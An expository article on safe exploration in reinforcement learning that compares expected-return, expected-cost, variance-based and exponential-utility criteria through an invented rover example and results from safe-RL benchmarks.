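# Expectation, variance and worst-case criteria as methods of safe exploration

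## What safe exploration asks of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. To find out which actions earn the most reward, it has to try some whose results it does not know. Researchers call this exploration. A bad trial in a simulator wastes a little computing time, but one on a helicopter or a surgical robot can do irreversible harm. Safe exploration is the problem of gathering the experience an agent needs while avoiding unacceptable harm during learning.

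An engineer who wants a cautious agent can borrow a rule from optimal control, the mathematical study of how to steer a system toward a goal. One rule picks the plan with the best average result, another subtracts a penalty for variance from that average, and a third picks the plan whose worst result is least bad. These rules rank finished plans, and it is far from obvious that any of them keeps an agent safe while it is still learning which plan to follow.

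### Tasks, policies and returns

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. An agent that follows a policy collects a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return is their sum,

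$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The return is a random quantity, since the same policy can earn a lot on one run and little on the next. Its average over all possible runs is the expected return. Any quantity by which one ranks policies is an optimality criterion. Expected return is the default in reinforcement learning.

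At the start, the agent does not know the transition probabilities or the rewards, so it cannot compute the best policy and has to work from estimates. The simplest way to improve these estimates is the ε-greedy strategy, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. García and Fernández (2015) compared thirty methods in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* and found this strategy among the most common. They describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions".

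### The rover example

In an invented example, a rover has ten days to work. Each day it can take a known road, which earns a reward of 1, or an unknown slope, which earns 3 if the ground is firm. If the ground is loose, the first try destroys the rover, and the total return is −100 regardless of what it had earned before. Its operators estimate a 2% chance that the ground is loose, and they do not discount later rewards. In version A, the rover has only these two options. In version B, it can also spend the first day measuring the slope, safely and without error, but it earns nothing that day.

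| Plan | Total if the slope is firm (98%) | Total if the slope is loose (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Road every day | 10 | 10 |
| Slope from the first day | 30 | −100 |
| Measure first, then choose (version B only) | 27 | 9 |

The totals for measuring come from the nine remaining days, at 3 a day on the slope if the ground is firm and 1 a day on the road if it is loose. A rover that drives the road for a few days before turning to the slope totals less than 30 if the ground is firm and still ends at −100 if it is loose, because driving the road gives it no information about the slope.

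Suppose an ε-greedy rover in version A currently rates the road higher than the slope, with ε at 0.1. Half of its random picks are the slope, so it has a 5% chance of trying the slope each day and about a 40% chance of trying it at least once in ten days. These chances would be the same even if the operators thought there was a 50% chance of loose ground.

The rover does not know whether the slope is firm or loose, and the answer is the same every day. This is an example of parameter uncertainty, which is ignorance of the environment's true probabilities that data can reduce. The set of models that the agent treats as possible is its uncertainty set. The rover's set contains two models, one for each kind of slope, and one measurement or one successful crossing is enough to determine which is true.

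Inherent uncertainty is randomness that remains even when the agent knows all the probabilities. For example, a rover might cross a slope once a day, with a known, independent 2% chance each time of being lost in a slide. The tenth crossing is as dangerous as the first, even after nine safe ones, and the chance of losing the rover over ten days is about 18%. Further measurement cannot reduce this risk. García and Fernández define the worst-case criterion separately for each kind of uncertainty, which matters because a danger that an agent can learn to rule out calls for different behaviour from one that it can only accept or avoid.

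### Traps and ergodicity

A wrecked rover is in a trap, a state from which an agent can never recover the performance it could have had. Researchers usually rule out traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which in this literature means that the agent can get from any state to any other by some policy. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally describe this as assuming that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". A robot helicopter learning to fly breaks the assumption the first time it crashes. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that almost all proposed exploration techniques presume ergodicity, and that authors present it as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems.

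The proofs rely heavily on this assumption. A typical guarantee for an exploring agent limits its regret, the difference between what it earned and what the best policy for the true environment would have earned. R-MAX, a well-known algorithm of this type, assumes that every poorly known transition yields the highest possible reward, which leads the agent to try what it has not yet tried. The agent then either earns a high reward or learns that its estimate was too optimistic. In an ergodic environment, each error loses a limited amount of reward because the agent can always get back to the good states, and over a long enough run the average loss shrinks to nothing. If the environment contains a trap, the agent can lose all future reward through a single error. R-MAX would send the rover of version A onto the slope on the first day. If the slope were loose and the mission had no end, the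 rover would be wrecked, and its total reward would fall behind what it would have earned on the road by 1 more every day.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, find the same assumption under different names in nearly all of the theory of sequential decisions. In bandit problems, where the agent chooses repeatedly and its choices do not change the situation it faces next, theorists need only assume that rewards, or at least their averages, are bounded. In MDPs, they assume either that the environment resets after each episode or that every state is reachable from every other. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, identify a less obvious form of the assumption in some definitions of regret, which compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. Under these definitions, an agent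 caught in a trap where all actions are equally bad has no further regret, as is true of the wrecked rover from the second day on.

*Safe Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 thesis proposal from the Czech Technical University in Prague, notes that common algorithms assume an ergodic or even "restartable" environment, but field roboticists cannot simply replace a robot after an action destroys it.

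An irreversible action is not necessarily harmful. A rover's mission may require it to descend into a crater it cannot climb out of. For this reason, Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, object to Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety as the ability to return to the start. They call it too strict because it excludes tasks where returning is impossible or unwanted. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) uses a narrower category, the dangerous environment, which is a non-ergodic environment where the agent's own destruction comes within reach infinitely often. Moldovan and Abbeel concede that nobody can require a guaranteed return, because some very unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break the system. They instead require a return with a probability that the user chooses.

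### A safe policy at the end, or safety on the way

Safe exploration concerns every action an agent takes while learning, whereas an optimality criterion describes only the policy that learning should end with. A method can therefore meet the criterion and still explore unsafely. For example, it may wreck forty rovers before it settles on a policy that never goes near a loose slope.

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning into methods that change the optimality criterion and methods that change how the agent explores. They write that most methods in the first group are designed to produce a safe policy at the end, not specifically to make exploration safe during learning. Their examples include Heger's worst-case learner of 1994 and Mihatsch and Neuneier's risk-sensitive learner of 2002. These researchers could therefore keep random action choices, or rely on the environment's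 randomness for exploration, without contradicting their aims.

Geibel and Wysotzki's 2005 method penalizes a policy for its probability of ending in an error state, such as a helicopter crash or a bankruptcy. But the agent needs experience of error states to estimate that probability, so, as García and Fernández point out, it must visit them repeatedly before it can avoid them.

Definitions of safe reinforcement learning have shifted on whether an agent must be safe while it learns. García and Fernández define it as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Because of the "or", this definition includes methods that are safe only after learning ends. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) requires the agent to satisfy the constraints during both training and deployment.

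In symbols the gap is easy to see. A common framework, the constrained MDP, asks for the highest expected return among policies whose expected cost stays under a limit, $E_\pi[C] \le \alpha$. That is a condition on one policy, averaged over its runs. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, set a harder condition for an agent that controls a system it does not yet understand. Its state $x_k$ and its control input $u_k$ must stay inside permitted sets at every step $k$ of a single run without resets:

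$$\Pr\big(x_k \in \mathcal{X} \text{ and } u_k \in \mathcal{U} \text{ for all } k\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The words "for all $k$" mean that the condition applies to every step, including the early ones when the agent is still unskilled. They also mean that $\delta$ limits the risk over the entire run. A 0.1% risk per action seems harmless, but over a thousand exploratory actions with independent risks, it gives a 63% chance of at least one accident.

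Prajapat and colleagues say that methods built on expected constraints typically ensure safety only for the final policy. García and Fernández view constrained methods slightly more favorably, saying that they confine random exploration to the region that satisfies the constraints. The two views are compatible, because this confinement protects an agent that already knows where the region ends, and an agent in an unknown system mostly doesn't know that yet. García and Fernández themselves list the failure to prevent fatal consequences in the short term as a drawback of constrained criteria.

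If an agent learns in a simulator, arguably only the finished policy needs to be safe. Pecka and colleagues took roughly this approach with a real search-and-rescue rover that had to learn how to tilt its flippers, the movable tracks at its corners, to get over a wooden pallet. The agent first learned in simulation for 10 to 30 rounds, each with about 150 runs. The reward was the distance covered in 30 seconds. Safety was judged separately, and a run counted as unsafe if the robot toppled, hit the ground hard or struck something with a delicate part. Pecka and colleagues prefer to keep reward and safety apart because it is usually unclear how to weigh them in a single sum.

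Their results support the worry about relying on reward alone. In two experiments without the safety constraint, the share of safe runs quickly fell almost to zero, and one of the two reached a higher reward than any constrained experiment. The best policies for distance were apparently unsafe. With the constraint, the researchers generally set a target of 80% safe runs, and the learner mostly fell somewhat short.

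The real robot still needed protection after learning in simulation. The simulator's reward estimates were approximate, so the researchers planned a few more rounds of learning on the robot. Before each trial, they tested the proposed policy in simulation and discarded it if it failed. This required what they call a cautious simulator, which may reject a safe policy but must never approve an unsafe one. Where an influential property of the ground was unknown, they proposed to simulate several values and use the worst result, which makes the worst-case criterion a filter on each trial rather than the goal of learning.

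Plaut and colleagues argue more generally that simulators are not enough, because sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet situations that no controlled setting contained. They add that a good policy is of no use if the agent causes irreparable damage before finding it. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), methods with theoretical safety guarantees still often struggle with complex, general-purpose tasks, while methods that do scale typically fail to ensure safety during learning.

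### The argument against the three criteria

Researchers propose risk-sensitive criteria as approaches to safe exploration. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* lists worst-case rules, exponentiated costs and limits on variance among these approaches. The case against relying on them follows.

1. In an average, gains offset harm. A policy with a small chance of disaster can therefore have the highest expected return.
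2. Variance measures how widely returns spread around their average. It does not measure harm.
3. Only a worst-case criterion rules harm out, because it ranks each policy by the lowest return the policy can lead to.
4. The worst case of an action that the agent has never tried is nearly always bad, since nothing in its experience excludes disaster.
5. So each criterion fails on one side. Expected return and mean-variance criteria give no guarantee of safety while the agent learns, and the worst-case criterion forbids the trials from which it would learn.

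The numbered form is a reconstruction from several sources, mostly García and Fernández. They observe that maximizing long-term reward does not necessarily avoid rare, large losses. Citing Geibel and Wysotzki, they add that a policy with a small variance can carry a large risk. They consider the worst-case criterion useful when avoiding risk is imperative but, following Mihatsch and Neuneier, "too restrictive" in general, because it gives weight to severe events so rare that they may never happen.

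That falls short of the argument for two reasons. First, calling the worst-case criterion useful is much weaker than saying that it alone rules out harm. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) does not grant even the weaker claim, objecting that approaches of this type only minimize risk and do not treat safety as a hard constraint. Second, the complaint about very rare events concerns inherent uncertainty, here slides known to be possible but improbable, while the claim about untried actions concerns ignorance. Plaut and colleagues come closest to that claim. They point out that an agent which can assume nothing about its environment faces a dilemma over everything it has not yet tried, because holding back might cost it an enormous gain and going ahead might ruin it. They conclude that the agent needs someone to ask for help, and they do not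 blame the choice of criterion.

García and Fernández reach a similar conclusion. They think it is difficult to find an objective that captures our intuitions about risk, and that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot completely avoid undesirable situations without some outside knowledge, beyond what it learns by interacting with the system. The rover in version B has some of this knowledge, because somebody has already assured it that taking the measurement is safe.

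## Why maximizing expected return does not keep an agent safe

The default rule in reinforcement learning is the risk-neutral criterion, which picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

$$\max_\pi E_\pi[G].$$

Maximizing expected return is called risk-neutral because, as García and Fernández explain, it ignores the variance of the return and every other feature of its distribution except the average. They reproduce an example by Heger in which a risk-neutral agent picks a policy that averages one point more than the alternative, although its worst run is 266 points lower.

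The rover example shows how easily gains can offset harm in an average. If the mission lasts only one day, the slope has an expected return of 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 100 = 0.94 and the road returns 1, so the rover stays on the road. Over ten days, the slope has an expected return of 0.98 × 30 − 0.02 × 100 = 27.4 and the road returns 10, so the rover drives onto the slope on the first day. The slope is as dangerous as before, but the rover has more days of reward to gain while the loss is still 100.

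This rover would also accept a much higher chance of destruction than 2%. It chooses the slope as long as the chance $p$ of loose ground is below about 15.4%, where $30(1-p) - 100p$ falls to 10. On a hundred-day mission, it would accept any chance up to 50%.

The rover's choice is harder to excuse in version B, because it could remove the danger entirely by taking one day to make a measurement. Measuring first has an expected return of 0.98 × 27 + 0.02 × 9 = 26.64, compared with 27.4 without measuring. The measurement loses a day worth 3 if the ground is firm, as it almost certainly is, and saves 109 if the ground is loose. Weighted by probability, the loss is 2.94 and the gain is 2.18, so the rover skips the measurement.

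An agent that maximizes expected return is sometimes cautious. The rover would measure first if the chance of loose ground were above about 2.7%, or if the mission lasted more than 48 days, because it would then have more reward to lose. But it takes the precaution only when doing so increases expected return.

### Making the penalty larger

An obvious reply is that 100 was too small a loss for a wrecked rover, and that the operators should have chosen a bigger number. This reply has some mathematics behind it. Suppose that a run earns between 0 and $R$ from the task, and that causing harm subtracts a penalty $C$. Suppose also that some harmless policy has an expected return of $v$. A policy that causes harm with probability $p$ has an expected return of at most $R - pC$. The optimal policy must do at least as well as the harmless one, so $R - pC \ge v$, and therefore

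$$p \le \frac{R - v}{C}.$$

The designer can make this bound as small as they like by raising $C$. In version A, $R$ is 30 and $v$ is 10, so the rover's chance of harm is at most $20/C$. The exact calculation gives nearly the same answer. The rover avoids the slope only if the loss exceeds 970, because 0.98 × 30 − 0.02 × 970 = 10.

Penalties work much better when the agent has a safe way to get information. In version B, the harmless policy of measuring first is worth 26.64 instead of 10, and any loss above 138 makes the rover take the measurement.

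But $p$ is the chance of harm according to the agent's own model. If the operators believe that the ground is loose with probability $p$, the loss has to exceed $20/p - 30$ to keep the rover of version A off the slope, which is 970 for a 2% chance, 19,970 for 0.1% and 199,970 for 0.01%. The less likely the operators think a disaster is, the larger the penalty they need, and the bound doesn't protect them if they are wrong about the chance. With a loss of 1,000, a rover whose operators put the chance at 1% drives onto the slope, even if half of all such slopes are in fact loose.

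They could guard against such mistakes by setting the loss very high, say at a million. The rover would then avoid any slope that it estimated had more than about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being loose. Few untested slopes would meet that limit, and in version A the rover would probably stay on the road for its whole mission.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make two objections to fixed penalties. First, a designer cannot check before training which penalty corresponds to the safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may fail to learn anything. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not make the agent safe throughout training.

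The bound above has the same gap, because it describes only the optimal policy.

### One run and no restart

A rover that goes straight to the slope has an expected return of 27.4, but its actual return is either 30 or −100. If an operator sent a thousand rovers to a thousand independent slopes, about 980 would succeed and about 20 would be lost, and by the law of large numbers the average return would be close to 27.4. An operator with one rover gets no such averaging. Moldovan argues in a Berkeley thesis, *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, that expected return is no longer an appropriate objective when there are no restarts and performance depends on a single return.

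Moldovan's objection goes too far as an argument against all averaging, but it seems right about expected return as engineers normally use it. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, derives the rule of maximizing an average from conditions on single choices, without assuming that those choices are repeated. But the theory averages utilities, which reflect the gambles a person would accept, while rewards in reinforcement learning usually count something simpler, such as distance covered or trips completed. An engineer who writes down −100 for a wrecked rover has probably not asked whether they would accept a 15% chance of losing it in exchange for 20 extra points.

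Repetition doesn't always help, either. If all thousand rovers drive onto the same slope at the same time, they all succeed or they are all lost, and the average is again 30 or −100. The law of large numbers requires risks that are at least roughly independent. Inherent uncertainty can produce such risks, as with separate slides on separate days, but parameter uncertainty about one slope is shared by every rover that drives onto it.

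### Limits on expected cost

Ray and colleagues propose replacing the fixed penalty with a constraint and making the constrained MDP, which limits expected cost, the standard framework for safe exploration. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* describes the constrained MDP as the prevalent formalism of recent years.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement accompanying Ray and colleagues' work, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

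Most algorithms make this adjustment with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price per unit of cost. The agent maximizes its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. The algorithm regularly updates the price by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{measured cost} - \text{limit})\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. In effect, this is a penalty that tunes itself, so the designer no longer has to guess its size.

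However, the limit still applies to an average. Suppose the rover's operators allow an expected 0.1 crashes per mission. A policy that crashes in one mission out of ten meets this limit exactly. The slope, with its 2% chance of a crash, is well within the limit, so the constraint does not change the rover's behavior.

A stricter limit of 0.01 forbids the rover from always taking the slope, but it can still take the slope some of the time. The optimal policy of a constrained MDP may be random, as Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. In version A, the best policy is to toss a fair coin and take the slope on heads and the road on tails, which gives exactly 0.01 expected crashes and an expected return of 18.7. In version B, the rover could measure first and never crash. The best policy under the constraint still skips the measurement half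 of the time, because this raises the expected return from 26.64 to 27.02 and the constraint does not penalize risk within the limit.

An expected total also ignores how violations accumulate. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that it equates infrequent severe events with frequent mild ones. For example, an agent can meet a limit of 25 unsafe steps per run on average by taking 25 in every run, or by taking 250 in one run out of ten and none in the others. Eckel and colleagues propose also measuring the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps, to distinguish a prolonged violation from scattered brief ones.

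Still, a limit on expected cost gives more protection than these examples might suggest. If $N$ is the number of crashes in a run, then $N$ is at least 1 whenever there is any crash, and so

$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le E[N].$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) use this inequality in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* to relate limits on expected cost to limits on the chance of any harm during a run. A limit of 0.1 expected crashes keeps the chance of a crash at or below 10%, and a limit of 0.001 keeps it at or below 0.1%. Such a limit has a clear advantage over a fixed penalty, because the designer knows the maximum chance of a crash in advance and does not have to weigh crashes against reward to get it.

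The inequality gives no useful bound once the limit reaches 1, because no probability exceeds 1, and a common limit in experiments is 25. The inequality also requires the true expected cost. An agent that estimates this cost from a mistaken model can exceed the limit without detecting it, just as a rover with a mistaken model can ignore a penalty.

### Violations that cancel out

During training, an agent follows a slightly different policy in each episode, and some of these policies may violate the constraint. Theorists therefore need a way to add up the violations. Let $V_k$ be the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$, and let $\alpha$ be the limit. Efroni and colleagues distinguish two sums over $K$ episodes:

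$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (V_k - \alpha) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\ V_k - \alpha).$$

In the signed sum on the left, an episode below the limit offsets one above it, which Efroni and colleagues call "error cancellations". The sum on the right counts only the amounts above the limit.

Suppose the limit is 0.1 and an agent alternates between a policy with a 20% chance of a crash and one that never crashes. After 1,000 episodes, the signed sum is zero, so by this measure the agent has a perfect record. The excess-only sum is 50, because the agent was 0.1 over the limit in 500 episodes.

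Efroni and colleagues analysed four learning algorithms. Two choose each episode's policy by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under constraints. For these, the researchers proved that the excess-only sum grows no faster than about $\sqrt{K}$, so the average excess per episode shrinks toward zero. The other two use Lagrange multipliers, and the researchers could bound only the signed sum for them. They left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible. This question matters in practice because many algorithms in use are based on Lagrangian methods.

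*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) showed that the weakness is in the algorithms, not only in the proofs. Lagrangian methods tend to oscillate. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the agent is unsafe, the agent becomes overcautious, $\lambda$ falls, and the agent becomes unsafe again. The policies are correct on average, but the agent never settles on a correct one. In a simulated task with five states and five actions, the standard algorithm kept violating the constraint for as long as it ran.

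Müller and colleagues then added a term that damps the oscillations, and proved that the excess-only sum of the new algorithm grows no faster than about $K^{0.93}$. The share of episodes with a violation above any given size therefore approaches zero as the number of episodes grows. However, the proven bound on that share shrinks only as $K^{-0.07}$, so halving it takes roughly 20,000 times as many episodes. The algorithm did better in their simulations, where they chose its settings by trial instead of from the theorem.

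How much cancellation matters depends on the type of harm. The alternating agent has 100 expected crashes in 1,000 episodes, as many as an agent that stays at the limit every time. So a bound on the signed sum limits the total expected harm of training, which may be all a designer needs if the accidents are minor and interchangeable. Müller and colleagues consider a different case, in which an autonomous vehicle hits a wall and then drives overly safely in the next episode, which does not undo the crash.

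Even the stronger guarantee allows some unsafe episodes. According to Müller and colleagues, no algorithm can explore an unknown constrained MDP without violations unless further assumptions hold, because the agent cannot know that an action is unsafe without trying it. Algorithms that guarantee zero violations rely on such assumptions, for instance that the agent starts with a safe policy.

### Violations measured in training

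The theorems above concern small tasks in which an algorithm can keep a separate record for every state. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks instead and handles much larger tasks, but usually without proofs. Ray and colleagues tested several deep reinforcement learning algorithms on eighteen simulated environments in which a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without touching hazards. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

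The table shows averages over all environments, as fractions of PPO's result. PPO is a standard algorithm, and here it optimized reward alone. PPO-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO. CPO, or Constrained Policy Optimization, recalculates its penalty at every update.

| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
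| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

By the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian had removed about 97% of the excess cost. Over all of training, though, it took about a quarter as many unsafe steps as the agent that ignored safety. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts only cost above the limit and the second counts every unsafe step, including those the limit allows.

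The results for a four-legged robot are more troubling. PPO-Lagrangian did a good deal of simulated damage and learned essentially nothing useful. It ended with a normalized return of 0.0 and a cost rate 22% as high as PPO's.

Ray and colleagues see a basic limitation in algorithms that neither model their environment nor store past experience, which must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They therefore consider methods with a memory or a model especially promising. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports a related problem with its own model-free method, which starts with a small allowance for cost and adjusts it during training. A lower starting allowance reduced the initial burst of violations but did not eliminate it, and the paper calls such a burst inevitable for this approach.

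These methods also come with few safety guarantees. Wachi and colleagues list eighteen algorithms that learn under an expected-cost limit by interacting with the environment. They report that twelve, including PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, have no theoretical guarantee of safety at any stage. Five have a guarantee only after learning has converged, and one, DOPE, has a guarantee during training as well.

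More recent measurements come from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to the 2019 environments. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), the violations that count as costs in the tasks it uses include touching hazards, leaving a safe region and exceeding a speed limit. *OmniSafe* (2023) reports that agents trained on reward alone had average costs of about 450 to 960 in speed-limited tasks, against a target of 25.

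In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how well Lagrange multipliers enforce the limit in eight of these tasks. They compared a fixed multiplier, chosen by an extensive search, with two rules that adjust the multiplier automatically. They tested each method at two limits per task, with ten training runs per limit. They recorded costs only over the last 5% of training, by which point the agents had trained for about 33 million steps.

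Even at that late stage, the average cost was above the limit in 18 of the 48 combinations of task, limit and method. Some misses were trivial, such as 25.35 against a limit of 25. Others were large, such as an automatic rule's average of 27.47 against a limit of 10 in one navigation task. Still, most costs under the stricter limits were low compared with the hundreds in the *OmniSafe* results. The multiplier clearly changes what agents learn, but it does not reliably keep their costs within the limit.

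The experiments also confirm that a good fixed penalty is hard to find, because the best value varied with the task and the limit. For a simulated four-legged walker with a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier cut the average cost to 0.52, but the average return fell to about −2,600, compared with more than 3,300 for both automatic rules. The fixed penalty was too severe, a problem Ray and colleagues had warned about.

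Some runs also exceeded the limit even when the average cost was within it. In another speed task, with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier had an average cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428. Costs cannot be negative, so some runs must have gone well over 400. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, since Lagrangian methods are not designed to enforce constraints strictly. A stricter limit would lower the average cost but would not necessarily reduce the variation between runs.

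## Why low variance is not the same as safety

Disasters tend to widen the spread of returns. The rover's slope returns either 30 or −100, whereas the road always returns 10. A designer who worries about disasters may therefore maximize the average return minus a penalty for the spread. Harry Markowitz proposed this method in 1952 for choosing investments. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, describe it as long established and widely used in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning.

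### Three ways to penalize spread

The variance of the return is its average squared distance from the mean, $\mathrm{Var}(G) = E[(G - E[G])^2]$. The mean-variance criterion is

$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi[G] - k\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(G),$$

where the weight $k$ is the amount of expected return that the designer would give up to lower the variance by 1. A variance limit instead asks for the highest expected return among policies whose variance is at most some number $V$.

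Exponential utility, which Howard and Matheson brought to MDPs in 1972, puts the return through an exponential function before averaging:

$$U_b = \frac{1}{b}\log E\big[e^{bG}\big].$$

Its connection with variance appears when $b$ is close to 0. The exponential then expands to

$$E\big[e^{bG}\big] = 1 + b\,E[G] + \tfrac{b^2}{2}E[G^2] + O(b^3).$$

Taking the logarithm, with $\log(1+x) = x - x^2/2 + \dots$, gives $b\,E[G] + \tfrac{b^2}{2}\big(E[G^2] - E[G]^2\big) + O(b^3)$. The bracket is the variance, so dividing by $b$ leaves

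$$U_b = E[G] + \tfrac{b}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + O(b^2).$$

A negative $b$ therefore penalizes variance, with a weight of about $|b|/2$, and a positive $b$ rewards it. García and Fernández first define a positive parameter as risk-averse, but below this same expansion they define a negative one as risk-averse. The negative sign is correct for the formula above. Some papers, such as *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), put a minus sign in the exponent, which makes a positive parameter risk-averse.

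### Choosing a weight for the rover

| Plan | Expected return | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Road every day | 10 | 0 |
| Slope from the first day | 27.4 | 331.24 |
| Measure first, then choose (version B only) | 26.64 | 6.35 |

In version A, a weight of 0.05 gives the slope a score of 27.4 − 0.05 × 331.24 = 10.84, just above the road's 10, so the rover drives onto the slope. A weight of 0.06 lowers the score to 7.53, and the rover stays on the road. The operators can't tell from the facts about the rover and the slope that 0.06 is a sensible weight and 0.05 is reckless. The weight needed to keep the rover on the road also depends on their estimate of the danger. If they thought the chance of loose ground was 0.1% instead of 2%, they would need a weight of about 1.18.

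The criterion does much better in version B. Of the three plans in the table, measuring first scores highest for every weight between about 0.0023 and 2.62. The largest of these weights is more than a thousand times the smallest, so the operators could guess badly and still get the right plan. Above 2.62, however, the rover skips the measurement and stays on the road. The measurement is harmless and the rover can lose at most one point by taking it, but it makes a much better return possible, which adds variance.

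A variance limit can even give a guarantee, provided that harm shows up as a very low return. By Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, the chance that a return falls at least $d$ below its mean is at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + d^2}.$$

Suppose the operators set a variance limit of 16. The road satisfies it, so the best permitted plan averages at least 10, and a return of −100 is at least 110 below that average. The chance of losing the rover is then at most 16/(16 + 110²), or about 0.13%. This bound is an argument for the limit, but it relies on the true mean and variance. Operators who are wrongly certain that the slope is firm will calculate a variance of zero for it.

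### Exponential utility as a softened worst case

With $b$ at −0.01, exponential utility gives the slope a value of 24.8, close to the 25.7 the expansion predicts. With $b$ at −0.05, the expansion predicts 19.1, but the true value is −23.2. The omitted terms now dominate, because $e^{bG}$ is about 148 for a return of −100 and only 0.22 for a return of 30. García and Fernández write that all approaches of this type associate risk with variance, but this is a fair description only when $b$ is close to zero. As $b$ becomes more negative, $U_b$ approaches the lowest possible return.

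Osogami showed in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012) that maximizing exponential utility is equivalent to a robust problem, meaning one in which the agent plans for an unfavourable model of the world. For rewards and a negative $b$, the equivalence, which *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) derives, is

$$\frac{1}{b}\log E_P\big[e^{bG}\big] = \min_Q \Big\{ E_Q[G] + \frac{1}{|b|}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \Big\}.$$

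Here $P$ is the agent's model and $Q$ is any alternative an imaginary adversary might substitute for it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far $Q$ departs from $P$ and is zero when they are the same. The adversary tries to make the expected return low but incurs a penalty for every departure from the model. (Osogami's paper, which deals with costs, gives the reciprocal of the correct weight on the divergence.) In a multi-step task, the adversary may alter the transition probabilities at each step and incurs a penalty each time.

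*InFlow* (2026), a paper on seasonal energy storage, gives a simple formula for the adversary's best choice when outcomes are costs. When they are rewards, the adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{bG}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the rover, this raises the chance of loose ground from 2% to 7% when $b$ is −0.01, and to 93% when $b$ is −0.05. The rover switches to the road when $b$ reaches about −0.028.

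So exponential utility gives some protection against wrong probabilities in the model, which the mean-variance criterion was not designed to provide. But the adversary can only reweight outcomes that the model includes. If the operators have given loose ground a probability of zero, no reweighting can raise it.

The parameter is also hard to choose. According to Panda and colleagues, it has no direct interpretation in terms of variance, and values can grow exponentially with it, which causes numerical trouble in problems of moderate size. García and Fernández write that the best policy may also depend on time. With discounting, this happens because later gambles involve smaller sums, so the agent becomes less cautious over time.

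### Good surprises and certain failures

A second slope could return 24.8 with a probability of 98% and 154.8 with a probability of 2%. Its mean of 27.4 and variance of 331.24 are the same as the original slope's. A mean-variance agent is therefore indifferent between a small chance of disaster and an equally small chance of a windfall. Exponential utility distinguishes the two slopes. With $b$ at −0.05, the second slope is worth 25.2 and the original −23.2.

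A variance penalty treats outcomes above the mean the same as outcomes equally far below it, so it can make an agent reject an offer that could only help it. Suppose the rover can accept a 1% chance of 1,000 extra points, with no possible loss. The offer has a mean of 10 and a variance of 9,900. With a variance weight of 0.01, its score is 10 − 99 = −89, so the rover declines.

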